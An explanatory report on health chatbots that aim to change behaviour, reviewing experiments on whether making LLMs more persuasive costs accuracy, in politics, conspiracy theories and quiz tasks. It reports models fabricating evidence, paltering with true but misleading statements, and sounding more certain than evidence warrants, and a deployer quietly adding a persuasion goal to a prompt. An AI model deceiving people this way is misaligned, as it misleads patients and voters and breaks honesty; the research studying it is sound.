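# Health chatbots that change behavior, and whether persuasion costs them accuracy

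## Health chatbots, persuasion and accuracy: the basic terms

Health chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations with people about their health. Some only answer questions, while organizations use others to persuade people to accept a vaccine, quit smoking or keep taking a prescribed medicine. Many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes its own replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that the methods that made LLMs more persuasive about politics also made their claims less accurate. If the same happens in health, a patient may take or refuse a treatment because of an inaccurate answer.

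A parent might ask a chatbot whether the HPV vaccine is safe for a 12-year-old daughter, without knowing that the local health department has instructed the chatbot to get the child vaccinated. HPV, the human papillomavirus, spreads through sexual contact and causes most cervical cancers. An honest answer would mostly serve the department's goal, because the evidence is a good argument for the vaccine. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing Vaccination*, describe the data on its safety and effectiveness as voluminous. But the parent may also ask about side effects, and a full answer about sore arms and fainting might put off someone who would have been persuaded by an answer that glossed over them.

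### Kinds of chatbot

A rule-based chatbot uses fixed rules to choose among replies that people wrote in advance. *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention* likens such programs to interactive flowcharts. When a parent taps "Is it safe?" on a menu, or types a question in which the program finds the word "safe", the program sends a paragraph that a nurse approved months earlier.

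An LLM chatbot writes each reply from scratch, repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. The deployer, the organization that offers the chatbot to the public, steers it with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions about its role, tone and limits. *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* (Shah, Buis and colleagues, 2026) describes using a prompt to build a chatbot for people with systemic sclerosis, a rare autoimmune disease. Trained peers had coached these patients by video, which was costly and hard to expand. The team prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a supportive peer coach and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice, without changing the model itself. A deployer can add an instruction such as "Get the child vaccinated" in the same way, with one line in the prompt.

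Retrieval lets an LLM use a library of vetted documents. Software converts the user's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages in the library whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its reply. This makes false statements less likely, but Shah and colleagues warn that a model can still misinterpret a passage or fail to use it. Retrieval also doesn't change the model's instructions, so a model told to persuade could use only the reassuring parts of an accurate leaflet.

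Other services combine a chatbot with human counselors or staff, who may answer the hard questions or follow up with people who drop out. In a Hong Kong vaccine trial reported in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a research assistant messaged and phoned participants to keep them engaged. Any effect of such a service should be attributed to the chatbot and the human support together.

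A chatbot's label or name doesn't reliably show what type it is. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials of "AI-based" chatbots in *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence among patients* and found that most of the programs appeared to run on preset workflows or rules. They therefore want trials to report how the chatbot produces its replies and whether humans step in. A chatbot can also change type while keeping its name. According to *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, Suzy, a chatbot for people in recovery from substance use disorder, started with menus and rules, and its developers later added an LLM.

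These differences limit how far the results of a trial of one type apply to another. A successful trial of a rule-based chatbot is evidence for one script. Experts can read that script in full before launch, and its accuracy changes only when somebody rewrites it. Nobody can read in advance everything an LLM will write, so researchers have to estimate its accuracy by sampling real conversations, and a new prompt can quickly change that accuracy. Yet most pooled analyses of mental health chatbots combine the types, according to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

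### Motivational interviewing

Designers of both rule-based and LLM chatbots borrow from motivational interviewing, a counseling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Li and colleagues list its four processes as engaging, focusing, evoking and planning. With the HPV parent, a counselor would build rapport, settle on the vaccine as the topic, ask what the parent hopes and fears, and only then discuss vaccination dates. The counselor shows empathy, helps the parent notice any gap between their values and their actions, avoids arguing when the parent resists, and builds the parent's confidence that they can act.

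The Hong Kong team wrote this pattern into a structured algorithm, while Shah and colleagues described it in the prompt. With this method, the chatbot mostly asks questions, so it makes few medical claims and has fewer chances to get one wrong. It can still steer users through its choice of questions.

### How trials measure an effect

A randomized trial assigns people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in what they receive. The comparator is what the comparison group receives. Du and colleagues sort comparators into no intervention, a self-help book and care from a human. The choice of comparator matters because a chatbot that works better than no intervention may still work less well than a leaflet. The persuasion effect is the difference between the groups in attitude, intention or behavior.

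For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report percentage points. If 40% of children in the comparison group get the vaccine and 44% in the chatbot group do, the gain is 4 percentage points. It is also a relative increase of 10%, which sounds more impressive. Similarly, the 27% advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues report for their best prompt is the difference between moving opinion by 10.60 points and by 8.34.

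Many health reviews use odds ratios instead. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so 1 means no difference. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) stress in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* that the size of the change a given ratio represents depends on the starting point. An odds ratio of 2 can mean that a behavior rises from 30% of people to about 46%, or from 3% to about 6%.

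A standardized effect size, written as *d*, *g* or SMD, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If hesitancy scores have a standard deviation of 6 and the groups' averages differ by 3, the effect is 0.5. Standardizing lets reviewers pool trials that used different questionnaires. Chen and colleagues follow the convention that effects below 0.2 are trivial, those from 0.2 up to 0.5 are small, those from 0.5 up to 0.8 are medium, and those of 0.8 or more are large.

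Each estimate comes with a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Du and colleagues put the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression at 0.27, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. Their estimate for LLM chatbots was higher, at 0.41, but its interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55. Because that interval includes both substantial harm and enormous benefit, the higher estimate is no evidence that LLM chatbots work better.

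### From knowledge to health

Trials also differ in how far they track a chatbot's effects. Several steps separate a chat about a vaccine from an improvement in someone's health, and an effect can disappear at any of them.

| Outcome | In the HPV example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The parent learns that the vaccine prevents cancer | The parent distrusts it anyway |
| Attitude | The parent thinks well of the vaccine | Other things feel more urgent |
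| Intention | The parent plans to have the child vaccinated | Cost, distance or forgetting gets in the way |
| Appointment | The parent books a visit | The family misses it |
| Verified behavior | A clinic record shows the dose | The child never gets the remaining doses |
| Health | The child avoids HPV disease as an adult | Few trials run long enough to find out |

The early steps do little to change behavior. Albarracín and colleagues cite a then-unpublished meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which giving people information about vaccination had an odds ratio for uptake of 1.04 and correcting misinformation had one of 0.94, so neither raised uptake. Brewer and colleagues were surprised to find that few randomized trials had changed what people think and feel about vaccines, and that those few barely raised uptake.

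Intention is closer to action, but people often don't do what they intend. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. An average change in intention of 0.66 standard deviations went with a change in behavior of 0.36. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Association of the HPV vaccination intention‒behavior gap with ehealth literacy*, surveyed women at a Chinese medical university. Of the 2,884 who wanted the HPV vaccine, 41.3% reported at least one dose, though the survey questioned each student only once and some may have had a dose later. In *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination*, a study of health professionals, 220 of the 316 who intended to get a flu vaccine got one, as did 31 of the 231 who didn't intend to.

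Many studies measure what people intend to do but not what they actually do. The review *Interactive, Narrative-Based Digital Health Interventions for Vaccine Communication* found 12 studies that measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, and only four of them also measured whether people got vaccinated.

How researchers verify behavior also matters. In the medication trials that Chen and colleagues pooled, the effect was 1.14 when patients reported their own pill-taking and 0.13 when researchers used pharmacy refill records. Different trials used different measures, so differences between the chatbots may explain part of the gap, but some of it is probably due to patients overreporting to please their coach.

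A chatbot can also skip the early steps. Brewer and colleagues found that the most effective vaccination programs were among those that make action easier without trying to change opinions, using reminders, default appointments and fewer practical obstacles. A chatbot that offers the parent a Thursday afternoon appointment may raise uptake without making any medical claims, so the increase need not make it less accurate.

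### Four ways to be inaccurate

A chatbot that uses medical claims to persuade people can make more than one kind of error. The most obvious is a false claim. For example, "The HPV vaccine has no side effects" is false because many people get a sore arm.

A chatbot can also be right about the direction of an effect and wrong about its size. Statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the risk of a heart attack. For example, a man's risk over ten years might be 8 in 100 without the drug and 6 in 100 with it (these numbers are invented). A chatbot that says the drug will halve his risk overstates the benefit. One that says it will cut his risk by a quarter is correct, although he may well imagine a larger benefit than two fewer heart attacks among 100 men like him. A chatbot can exaggerate the risks of refusing the drug in the same way.

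Omission is harder to spot. Suppose the parent asks what to watch for after the injection. The chatbot replies that millions of girls have had the vaccine and that regulators continue to monitor it. Both statements are true, but the reply leaves out that some adolescents faint after an injection, and the parent concludes there is nothing to watch for. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) uses "misleading" for content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. Ethicists call it paltering when a speaker misleads someone with true statements.

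Finally, false certainty means presenting a likely outcome as guaranteed. An example is telling a parent that the HPV vaccine will protect their daughter for life. This may prove true, but the first HPV vaccine reached the market in 2006, so nobody has yet followed a vaccinated girl into old age.

Fact-checkers usually check one claim at a time, which works best for catching false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues use one model to list every checkable claim in a conversation and a second model, with web search, to rate each claim from 0 to 100. They count a claim as accurate if it scores above 50, and they define accuracy as the share of claims that do. Information density is the number of checkable claims in a conversation. On a sample of messages, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

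"No side effects" should fail such a check. "Halves your risk" might score 60, because the drug does lower the risk, and would then count as much as a flawless statement. Whether "protected for life" passes depends on whether the checker treats missing evidence as an error. The failure to mention fainting isn't counted, because there is no claim to rate.

Checking the logic of an answer is not enough to show whether it misleads, because an answer can mislead even when all its premises are true. It is better to judge the reply as a whole. The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) describes a test, AI-LIEDAR, that sorts replies into fully truthful, partially truthful (through omission, for example) and entirely false. To use it on vaccine advice, evaluators would first have to decide what a complete answer contains.

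### Accuracy cost

An accuracy cost is the fall in a chatbot's accuracy that comes with a change meant to make it more persuasive. To demonstrate one, researchers have to vary how persuasive the chatbot is, keep everything else the same, and measure the accuracy of each version.

For the HPV chatbot, researchers could randomly assign half the parents to a version with the prompt "answer the parent's questions", and the rest to the same model with the added line "get the child vaccinated". Suppose 50% of children in the first group and 54% in the second get a dose, while the share of accurate claims drops from 92% to 86%. The added line would have raised uptake by 4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 6. If accuracy had dropped with no gain in uptake, the line would only have made the chatbot worse. The definition applies whether or not the false claims helped persuade parents.

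Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of design, with randomly assigned prompts and versions of the same model with and without training for persuasion. A trial that compares one chatbot with a leaflet can show that the chatbot persuades, but even a careful fact check of its replies would not show how accurate a less persuasive version would have been. Fact checks of chatbots that nobody has told to persuade lack a persuasive version for comparison. If accuracy means the share of claims that pass a fact check, a prompt that only made the chatbot mention fainting less would not change the score. An experiment on vaccine advice would therefore also need to check each reply against a list of facts the parent should hear.

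## Political persuasion experiments that found a loss of accuracy

The largest experiments to measure a loss of accuracy were about politics. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them discuss political issues with 19 different LLMs. The three studies, published together in *Science* in December 2025, had 76,977 participants in total, but 42,357 individuals, because some people joined more than one study.

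Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for 2 to 10 turns, and then rated the same statements again. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the person of one position from a politically balanced set of 707, on subjects such as housing, immigration and health care. The control group had no persuasive conversation, and most chatted about something nonpolitical. The researchers compared the two groups' final ratings. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

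They randomly varied the model, its prompt, its training and whether it had information about the user.

### What made the models more persuasive

The researchers tested eight prompts. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and most of the others added a strategy from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or pointing out that other people agree. The information prompt, which asked for lots of high-quality facts and evidence, moved opinion the most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The second most persuasive prompt moved opinion 1.37 points more than the basic one.

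Deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. In this strategy, the model draws out the user's views, much as a motivational interviewer would, before arguing. The researchers caution that the result applies to LLMs and that a human canvasser might do better, for instance because people may see an AI as less empathetic.

Training also affected how persuasive the models were. The more successful of two methods used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a user's opinion would move. In each new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasion effect of two open Llama models from Meta by 2.32 points, from a base of 7.3, and made the smaller one at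 least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar for picking the best one to make much difference.

The other method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. It added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. Giving the models information about the user, a widely feared technique, added 0.43 points.

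The most persuasive prompts also produced the largest number of checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across everything the researchers varied, information density explained 44% of the differences in persuasion.

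The prompts were assigned at random, so they must have caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. But the extra claims may not explain all of the extra persuasion, because a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model argue more clearly or sound more confident. The correlation between claim density and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

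### When accuracy fell, and when it rose

The automated fact check covered 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and 81% passed. Its ratings correlated more strongly with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84) than the professionals' ratings did with each other (0.67). But the 198 messages the professionals rated all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the validation didn't cover the models whose accuracy fell furthest.

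The table compares the main changes, with persuasion in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Change | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt | +2.29 (all models, against the basic prompt) | 78% to 62% (GPT-4o of March 2025, against the other prompts) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 points |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.89 points |
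| Ten times the training compute, open models | +1.83 | +5.02 points |

The information prompt reduced accuracy the most, even though it called for high-quality facts. With this prompt, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also fell, from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a smaller drop. The reward model reduced accuracy much less, by about two claims in every hundred.

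The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. They are probably the same size, but OpenAI trained them differently and doesn't disclose how. The newer version may have become more persuasive and less accurate for unrelated reasons.

Persuasion and accuracy didn't always move in opposite directions. Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate without making them noticeably more persuasive. Among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Whether a more persuasive chatbot is less accurate therefore depends on how it became more persuasive.

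A political campaign would probably combine these methods. To estimate the result, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose mix of model, prompt, training and personalization should persuade best. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, or about 6.8 inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9. (The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly lower figures for the most persuasive setup, 22.1 claims and 29.7%.)

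In the most persuasive setup, the error rate nearly doubled and the number of inaccurate claims rose more than sevenfold, mainly because the models made four times as many claims. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 4.7 to 15.8.

### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Accuracy could have fallen as persuasion rose for two reasons. False claims might persuade better than true ones, since a model that makes up its evidence can make up whatever suits the argument. Or models might persuade people by making more claims, and get more of them wrong as a byproduct.

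Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods persuade by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered accuracy by 2.51 points and moved opinion by 0.73 points less, though the difference in opinion may be due to chance. Telling the model to fabricate clearly didn't make it much more persuasive, but the test was weak because the two groups of participants heard almost equally accurate arguments. In a conversation with 20 claims, 2.51 points is about half a claim.

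The researchers also compared all the versions they had tested, using a regression of this form:

opinion change = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

An accurate claim adds *b* to the predicted opinion change, and an inaccurate one adds *b* + *c*. If falsehoods persuaded better than truths, *c* would be positive. In the third study, *b* was 0.31 and *c* was −0.30, so each additional accurate claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. In the second study, *b* was 0.49 and *c* was −0.35, although the true value of *c* could be zero. No study found a significantly positive *c*.

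The most negative value, −3.45, came from the first round of conversations. That round included some very small models, one of which got most of its claims wrong, and such models may also have argued badly in other ways. The whole analysis has this problem to some degree, because versions that made more errors also differed in other ways. Still, the results of both tests support the byproduct explanation. Experiments that assign a model to argue for a true or a false claim test this more directly.

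*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests that the share of errors rises with the number of claims because models eventually run out of reliable facts. If a model has to argue for nationalizing the railways, its first few facts are likely to be well known and well documented. If it needs 25, it may have to use facts it has learned less well, or make some up. AISI presents this explanation as one possibility and leaves it to future research.

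A model instructed to supply evidence may also lose accuracy because it makes more specific claims, such as exact percentages and dates, which are easier to get wrong than general statements. In that case, errors should appear from the start of a conversation. If the model instead runs out of facts, later claims should be less accurate than early ones.

### Election conversations in three countries

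*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the second major set of experiments, in which chatbots argued for real candidates. These took place before the 2024 US presidential election (2,306 people in the main analysis), the 2025 Canadian federal election (1,530) and the 2025 Polish presidential election (2,118). Another experiment, with about 500 people, concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

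In the election experiments, participants said which candidate they leaned toward and wrote about why an issue or a candidate's personal qualities mattered to them. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They gave the chatbot the participant's answers and told it to be respectful, concise and fact-based. The conversation lasted about three rounds.

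Afterward, the groups that had talked to opposing chatbots differed in candidate preference by 2.9 points out of 100 in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Because these figures compare two groups pushed in opposite directions, they are not directly comparable with the effects in the UK studies, which used a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the US experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes. Opinions on psychedelics were easier to move. Among people without extreme views on the ballot measure, support differed by 22.7 points between the "yes" and "no" chatbot groups.

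#### Chatbots without facts

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to stay general and avoid specific facts. The gap between the two sides shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This agrees with the UK finding that information is what persuades, but part of the loss may come from weaker arguing in general. The Canadian prompt without facts also left out the instructions to use compelling arguments and answer objections, and in both countries these chatbots did less to rebut counterarguments and encourage reflection.

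Without the facts, the chatbots' accuracy scores were 4.7 points lower in Canada and about the same in Poland. So the more persuasive version, which used facts, was at least as accurate as the less persuasive one, unlike in the UK experiments.

Two differences in method may explain this. The first is how accuracy was scored. The UK team rated individual claims, while Lin and colleagues used a model from the search company Perplexity to rate whole messages from 0 to 100. Its ratings sometimes penalized one-sidedness as well as error. In the US experiment, a message that praised Kamala Harris for her transparency and integrity got a 0 on the grounds that it was subjective and heavily biased. A chatbot that has to avoid facts may have little to offer except this kind of praise.

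The prompts also differed in how many facts they called for. The ordinary election prompt asked for a succinct, fact-based case, while the UK information prompt asked for as much evidence as possible. A model may give a few facts accurately and start making errors only when it needs many, which would fit the idea that it runs out of reliable facts.

The message-by-message data don't support that idea, at least for short conversations. In the US experiment, accuracy rose by about 5.6 points from one message to the next. Most of the increase came from the pro-Trump chatbot, which started low, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. Three short rounds may also be too few to use up a model's reliable facts about a presidential candidate. The explanation should apply best to long conversations, but nobody seems to have tested it there by comparing the first five claims in a 25-claim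 conversation with the last five.

#### Accuracy by side

The chatbots that argued for candidates on the right were less accurate. The pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower on accuracy than the pro-Harris one. The gaps were smaller in Canada, where the chatbot for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre scored 4.7 points lower, and in Poland, where the one for Karol Nawrocki scored 6.3 points lower. On psychedelics, the two sides had similar scores.

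Lin and colleagues checked whether one unusual model or a biased fact-checker could explain the US gap. They had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants, and the pro-Trump replies again scored lower for accuracy. They also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to judge Perplexity's fact-checking verdicts on 80 statements, and on average the group agreed with every verdict. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) found the factual errors concerning, especially those supporting right-wing positions. They have also warned that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge, even when the models are told to be truthful.

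The pro-Trump chatbot made more errors than the pro-Harris one but was not obviously more persuasive. The share of people who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after they talked to it, while the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 2.1 points. This is only weak support for the byproduct explanation, because the candidates differed in many ways besides the accuracy of their chatbots.

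### Paid participants, automated checks and older models

Both teams studied people who had agreed to take part in research, and the election participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside a study, few people may want to spend nine minutes listening to a chatbot argue for a tax policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found much the same results after weighting their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education. They also cite earlier research in which the effects of messages on paid online samples correlated strongly with those on representative samples. The ranking of the prompts is therefore more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact number of points each one gained.

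The experiments also measured only what people said. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of the election paper, pointed out in the published reviews that it didn't measure behavior such as turnout or donations. The same referee wanted an experiment that deliberately added or removed misinformation, because without one the researchers couldn't say what false statements contributed to persuasion. The Canadian and Polish experiments later tested the use of facts but didn't vary whether the facts were true.

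The absolute accuracy figures are uncertain because the checking was automated. In the UK experiments, 70% of claims by GPT-4.5 without persuasion training passed the check in the second study and 81% in the third, although both studies drew on the same list of issues. The pass rate for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 80% to 89%. Something other than the model must have changed, perhaps the search results or the mix of conversations. Comparisons within a study avoid most of this problem because the same checker rated the versions being compared over the same period.

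Even then, the checker might fail to find support for true claims more often when they are obscure. It would then underrate the accuracy of a prompt that produces many such claims, which could explain some of the fall from 78% to 62%.

Developers have since replaced the models in both papers with newer ones, which may still have the same problem. In the second UK study, the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. Researchers have to measure the size of any loss of accuracy again for each new model.

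In every political conversation in these experiments, the chatbot was told to persuade. The UK studies compare stronger persuasion with weaker persuasion, and the election studies compare chatbots arguing for opposing sides. Neither set includes a chatbot that simply answered questions about the same issues, so a health department can't use them to estimate how much adding "get the child vaccinated" to a neutral prompt would reduce accuracy.

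## Experiments that compare arguing for true and for false claims

Most health campaigns argue for something the evidence supports. The UK studies can't show whether LLMs are more accurate when they do the same, because many political disputes, such as those over housing or immigration, have no right answer. Three other teams tested this with questions that usually do have one. They had LLMs argue for the true side in some conversations and the false side in others.

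### Conspiracy theories, with and without an instruction to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The analysis covers people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. They exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and then rated the theory again. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

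The first results, from January 2026, cover 2,724 people in three experiments. Standard GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The difference in size between those two effects could easily be due to chance. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards had similar effects. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after talking to the standard model, which made up evidence for the theory.

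How convincing the chatbot seemed was a poor guide to its accuracy. On average, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and said they contained more new information. But the false beliefs were easy to correct. After a second chatbot went through the false claims, average belief fell to 3.2 points below its starting level, and the chemtrails participant's belief fell to 10%.

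In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Change in belief, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 |
| Average accuracy score, free to lie | 77 | 89 |
| Average accuracy score, told to be accurate | 90 | 91 |
| Clearly false claims, free to lie | 22.8% | 4.5% |
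| Clearly false claims, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The accuracy scores here are average ratings from 0 to 100, whereas the UK team reported the share of claims that passed. The first four rows give the January figures. For a later revision, the researchers rescored only the concrete claims that bore on the theory, about 12 of the 35 or so claims in a conversation. The last two rows show how many of those claims scored below 40. With the instruction, the average scores on this stricter measure were 85.6 for the theory and 89.9 against it, so a small gap remained. (The revision also puts the changes in belief with the instruction at 4.55 and 10.98 points, slightly lower than before.)

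A chatbot that promotes a well-supported vaccine is in much the same position as the model that argued against a conspiracy theory. That model made few clearly false claims even when it was allowed to invent evidence. Telling it to be accurate made it 1.7 points less persuasive, but this difference may be due to chance, especially as the researchers recruited participants for each experiment separately. In the most persuasive UK setup, by comparison, 30% of claims were inaccurate. The two teams used different fact-checkers and cutoffs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model can argue hard and stay mostly accurate when the evidence supports its position.

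When GPT-4o was assigned to argue for the false theory, the instruction removed more than half of the persuasion effect. In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory. It often began to, then turned against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in this group, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the other conversations to produce the overall average of +4.8. Nearly half of the lost persuasion therefore came from conversations in which the model failed to argue its side, and the rest came from weaker arguments.

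The revision added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 people, and found that the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. This result may not apply to health requests, because a request to promote a vaccine with a small benefit looks like ordinary health advice, and a model would probably comply.

### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when its claims were mostly true. When it was instructed to be accurate, belief rose by 8.2 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering (misleading people with true statements). The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side to imply something false.

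A health chatbot could do the same for a good cause. To promote a booster, it might tell a healthy 20-year-old that people in a study who had the booster were less likely to end up in the hospital. If most of the people in that study were over 70, the statement would be true, and a fact-checker who rated it on its own would pass it, but it would still mislead the 20-year-old.

The evidence for paltering is indirect. The researchers inferred it from high accuracy scores and a remaining persuasion effect, and didn't count how often the model's claims implied something false. Some of the effect may also have come from the 5.9% of claims that were clearly false. At 12 claims per conversation, that is less than one false claim per conversation, which seems too few to explain the whole effect.

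In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked directly for misleading statements. They had LLMs and people argue for assigned answers to factual questions, allowed them to say false things, and then used another model to label 3,563 conversations. When LLMs argued for a wrong answer, they made misleading statements in 68% of conversations and false ones in 94%. Only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones.

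So models that are free to lie rarely rely on paltering alone. They may palter more when an instruction rules out lying. If so, telling a chatbot to be accurate would replace some of its false claims with true but misleading ones. But the 1.4% figure is uncertain, because the human raters who checked the labels often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Their agreement score was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Patients are unlikely to spot paltering if people looking for it can't agree on it.

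### Right and wrong quiz answers

People might be unusually easy to sway about conspiracy theories because most have never checked the facts. Quiz questions allow a similar comparison on more ordinary subjects.

The first study in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while talking to a human persuader or the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

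| Who argued | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Nobody (quiz takers alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and harmed them more when it argued for the wrong one. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. That gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because most people would have picked the right answer anyway. Compared with the accuracy of people working alone, Claude's right answers raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its wrong answers lowered it by 15.1, so it moved people at least as far toward falsehood as toward truth. A second study, which used DeepSeek v3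 and added questions about finance and conspiracy theories, found a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5.

The researchers also looked for features of Claude's writing that could explain its advantage over people. Of the five they tested together, only the use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" clearly helped. They counted words without checking the context, so this result is tentative. If it holds, a chatbot could become more persuasive by sounding more certain than the evidence justifies, without adding any false facts.

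Jones and colleagues found that LLMs were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but only with people who were confident in their answers. When someone was 50% confident, a model was about equally likely to change their mind whether it argued for the truth or against it. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed when arguing for the truth. The difference came mostly from people who were confident in a correct answer and resisted arguments for a wrong one. People tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, so a typical patient may have little of this resistance to false claims.

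The two sides differed far more in accuracy than in persuasiveness. LLMs made false statements in 94% of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer, but in only 7% when they argued for a right one. Most of the unnecessary errors that the researchers examined were wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. For example, GPT-5 correctly argued that the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to that size, but sometimes said Mount Everest would then be about 0.15 mm tall, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. A vaccine chatbot might similarly recommend the right vaccine but give the wrong percentage for its protection.

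The true answer was probably also the one the model would have given without being told what to argue. Jones and colleagues point out that an LLM might argue better for whatever answer it gives by default. A model's training usually favors the medical consensus, so on health questions its default answer will mostly match the true one. The two could differ when official advice changes after the model's training ends.

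### Whether people notice an assistant that is always wrong

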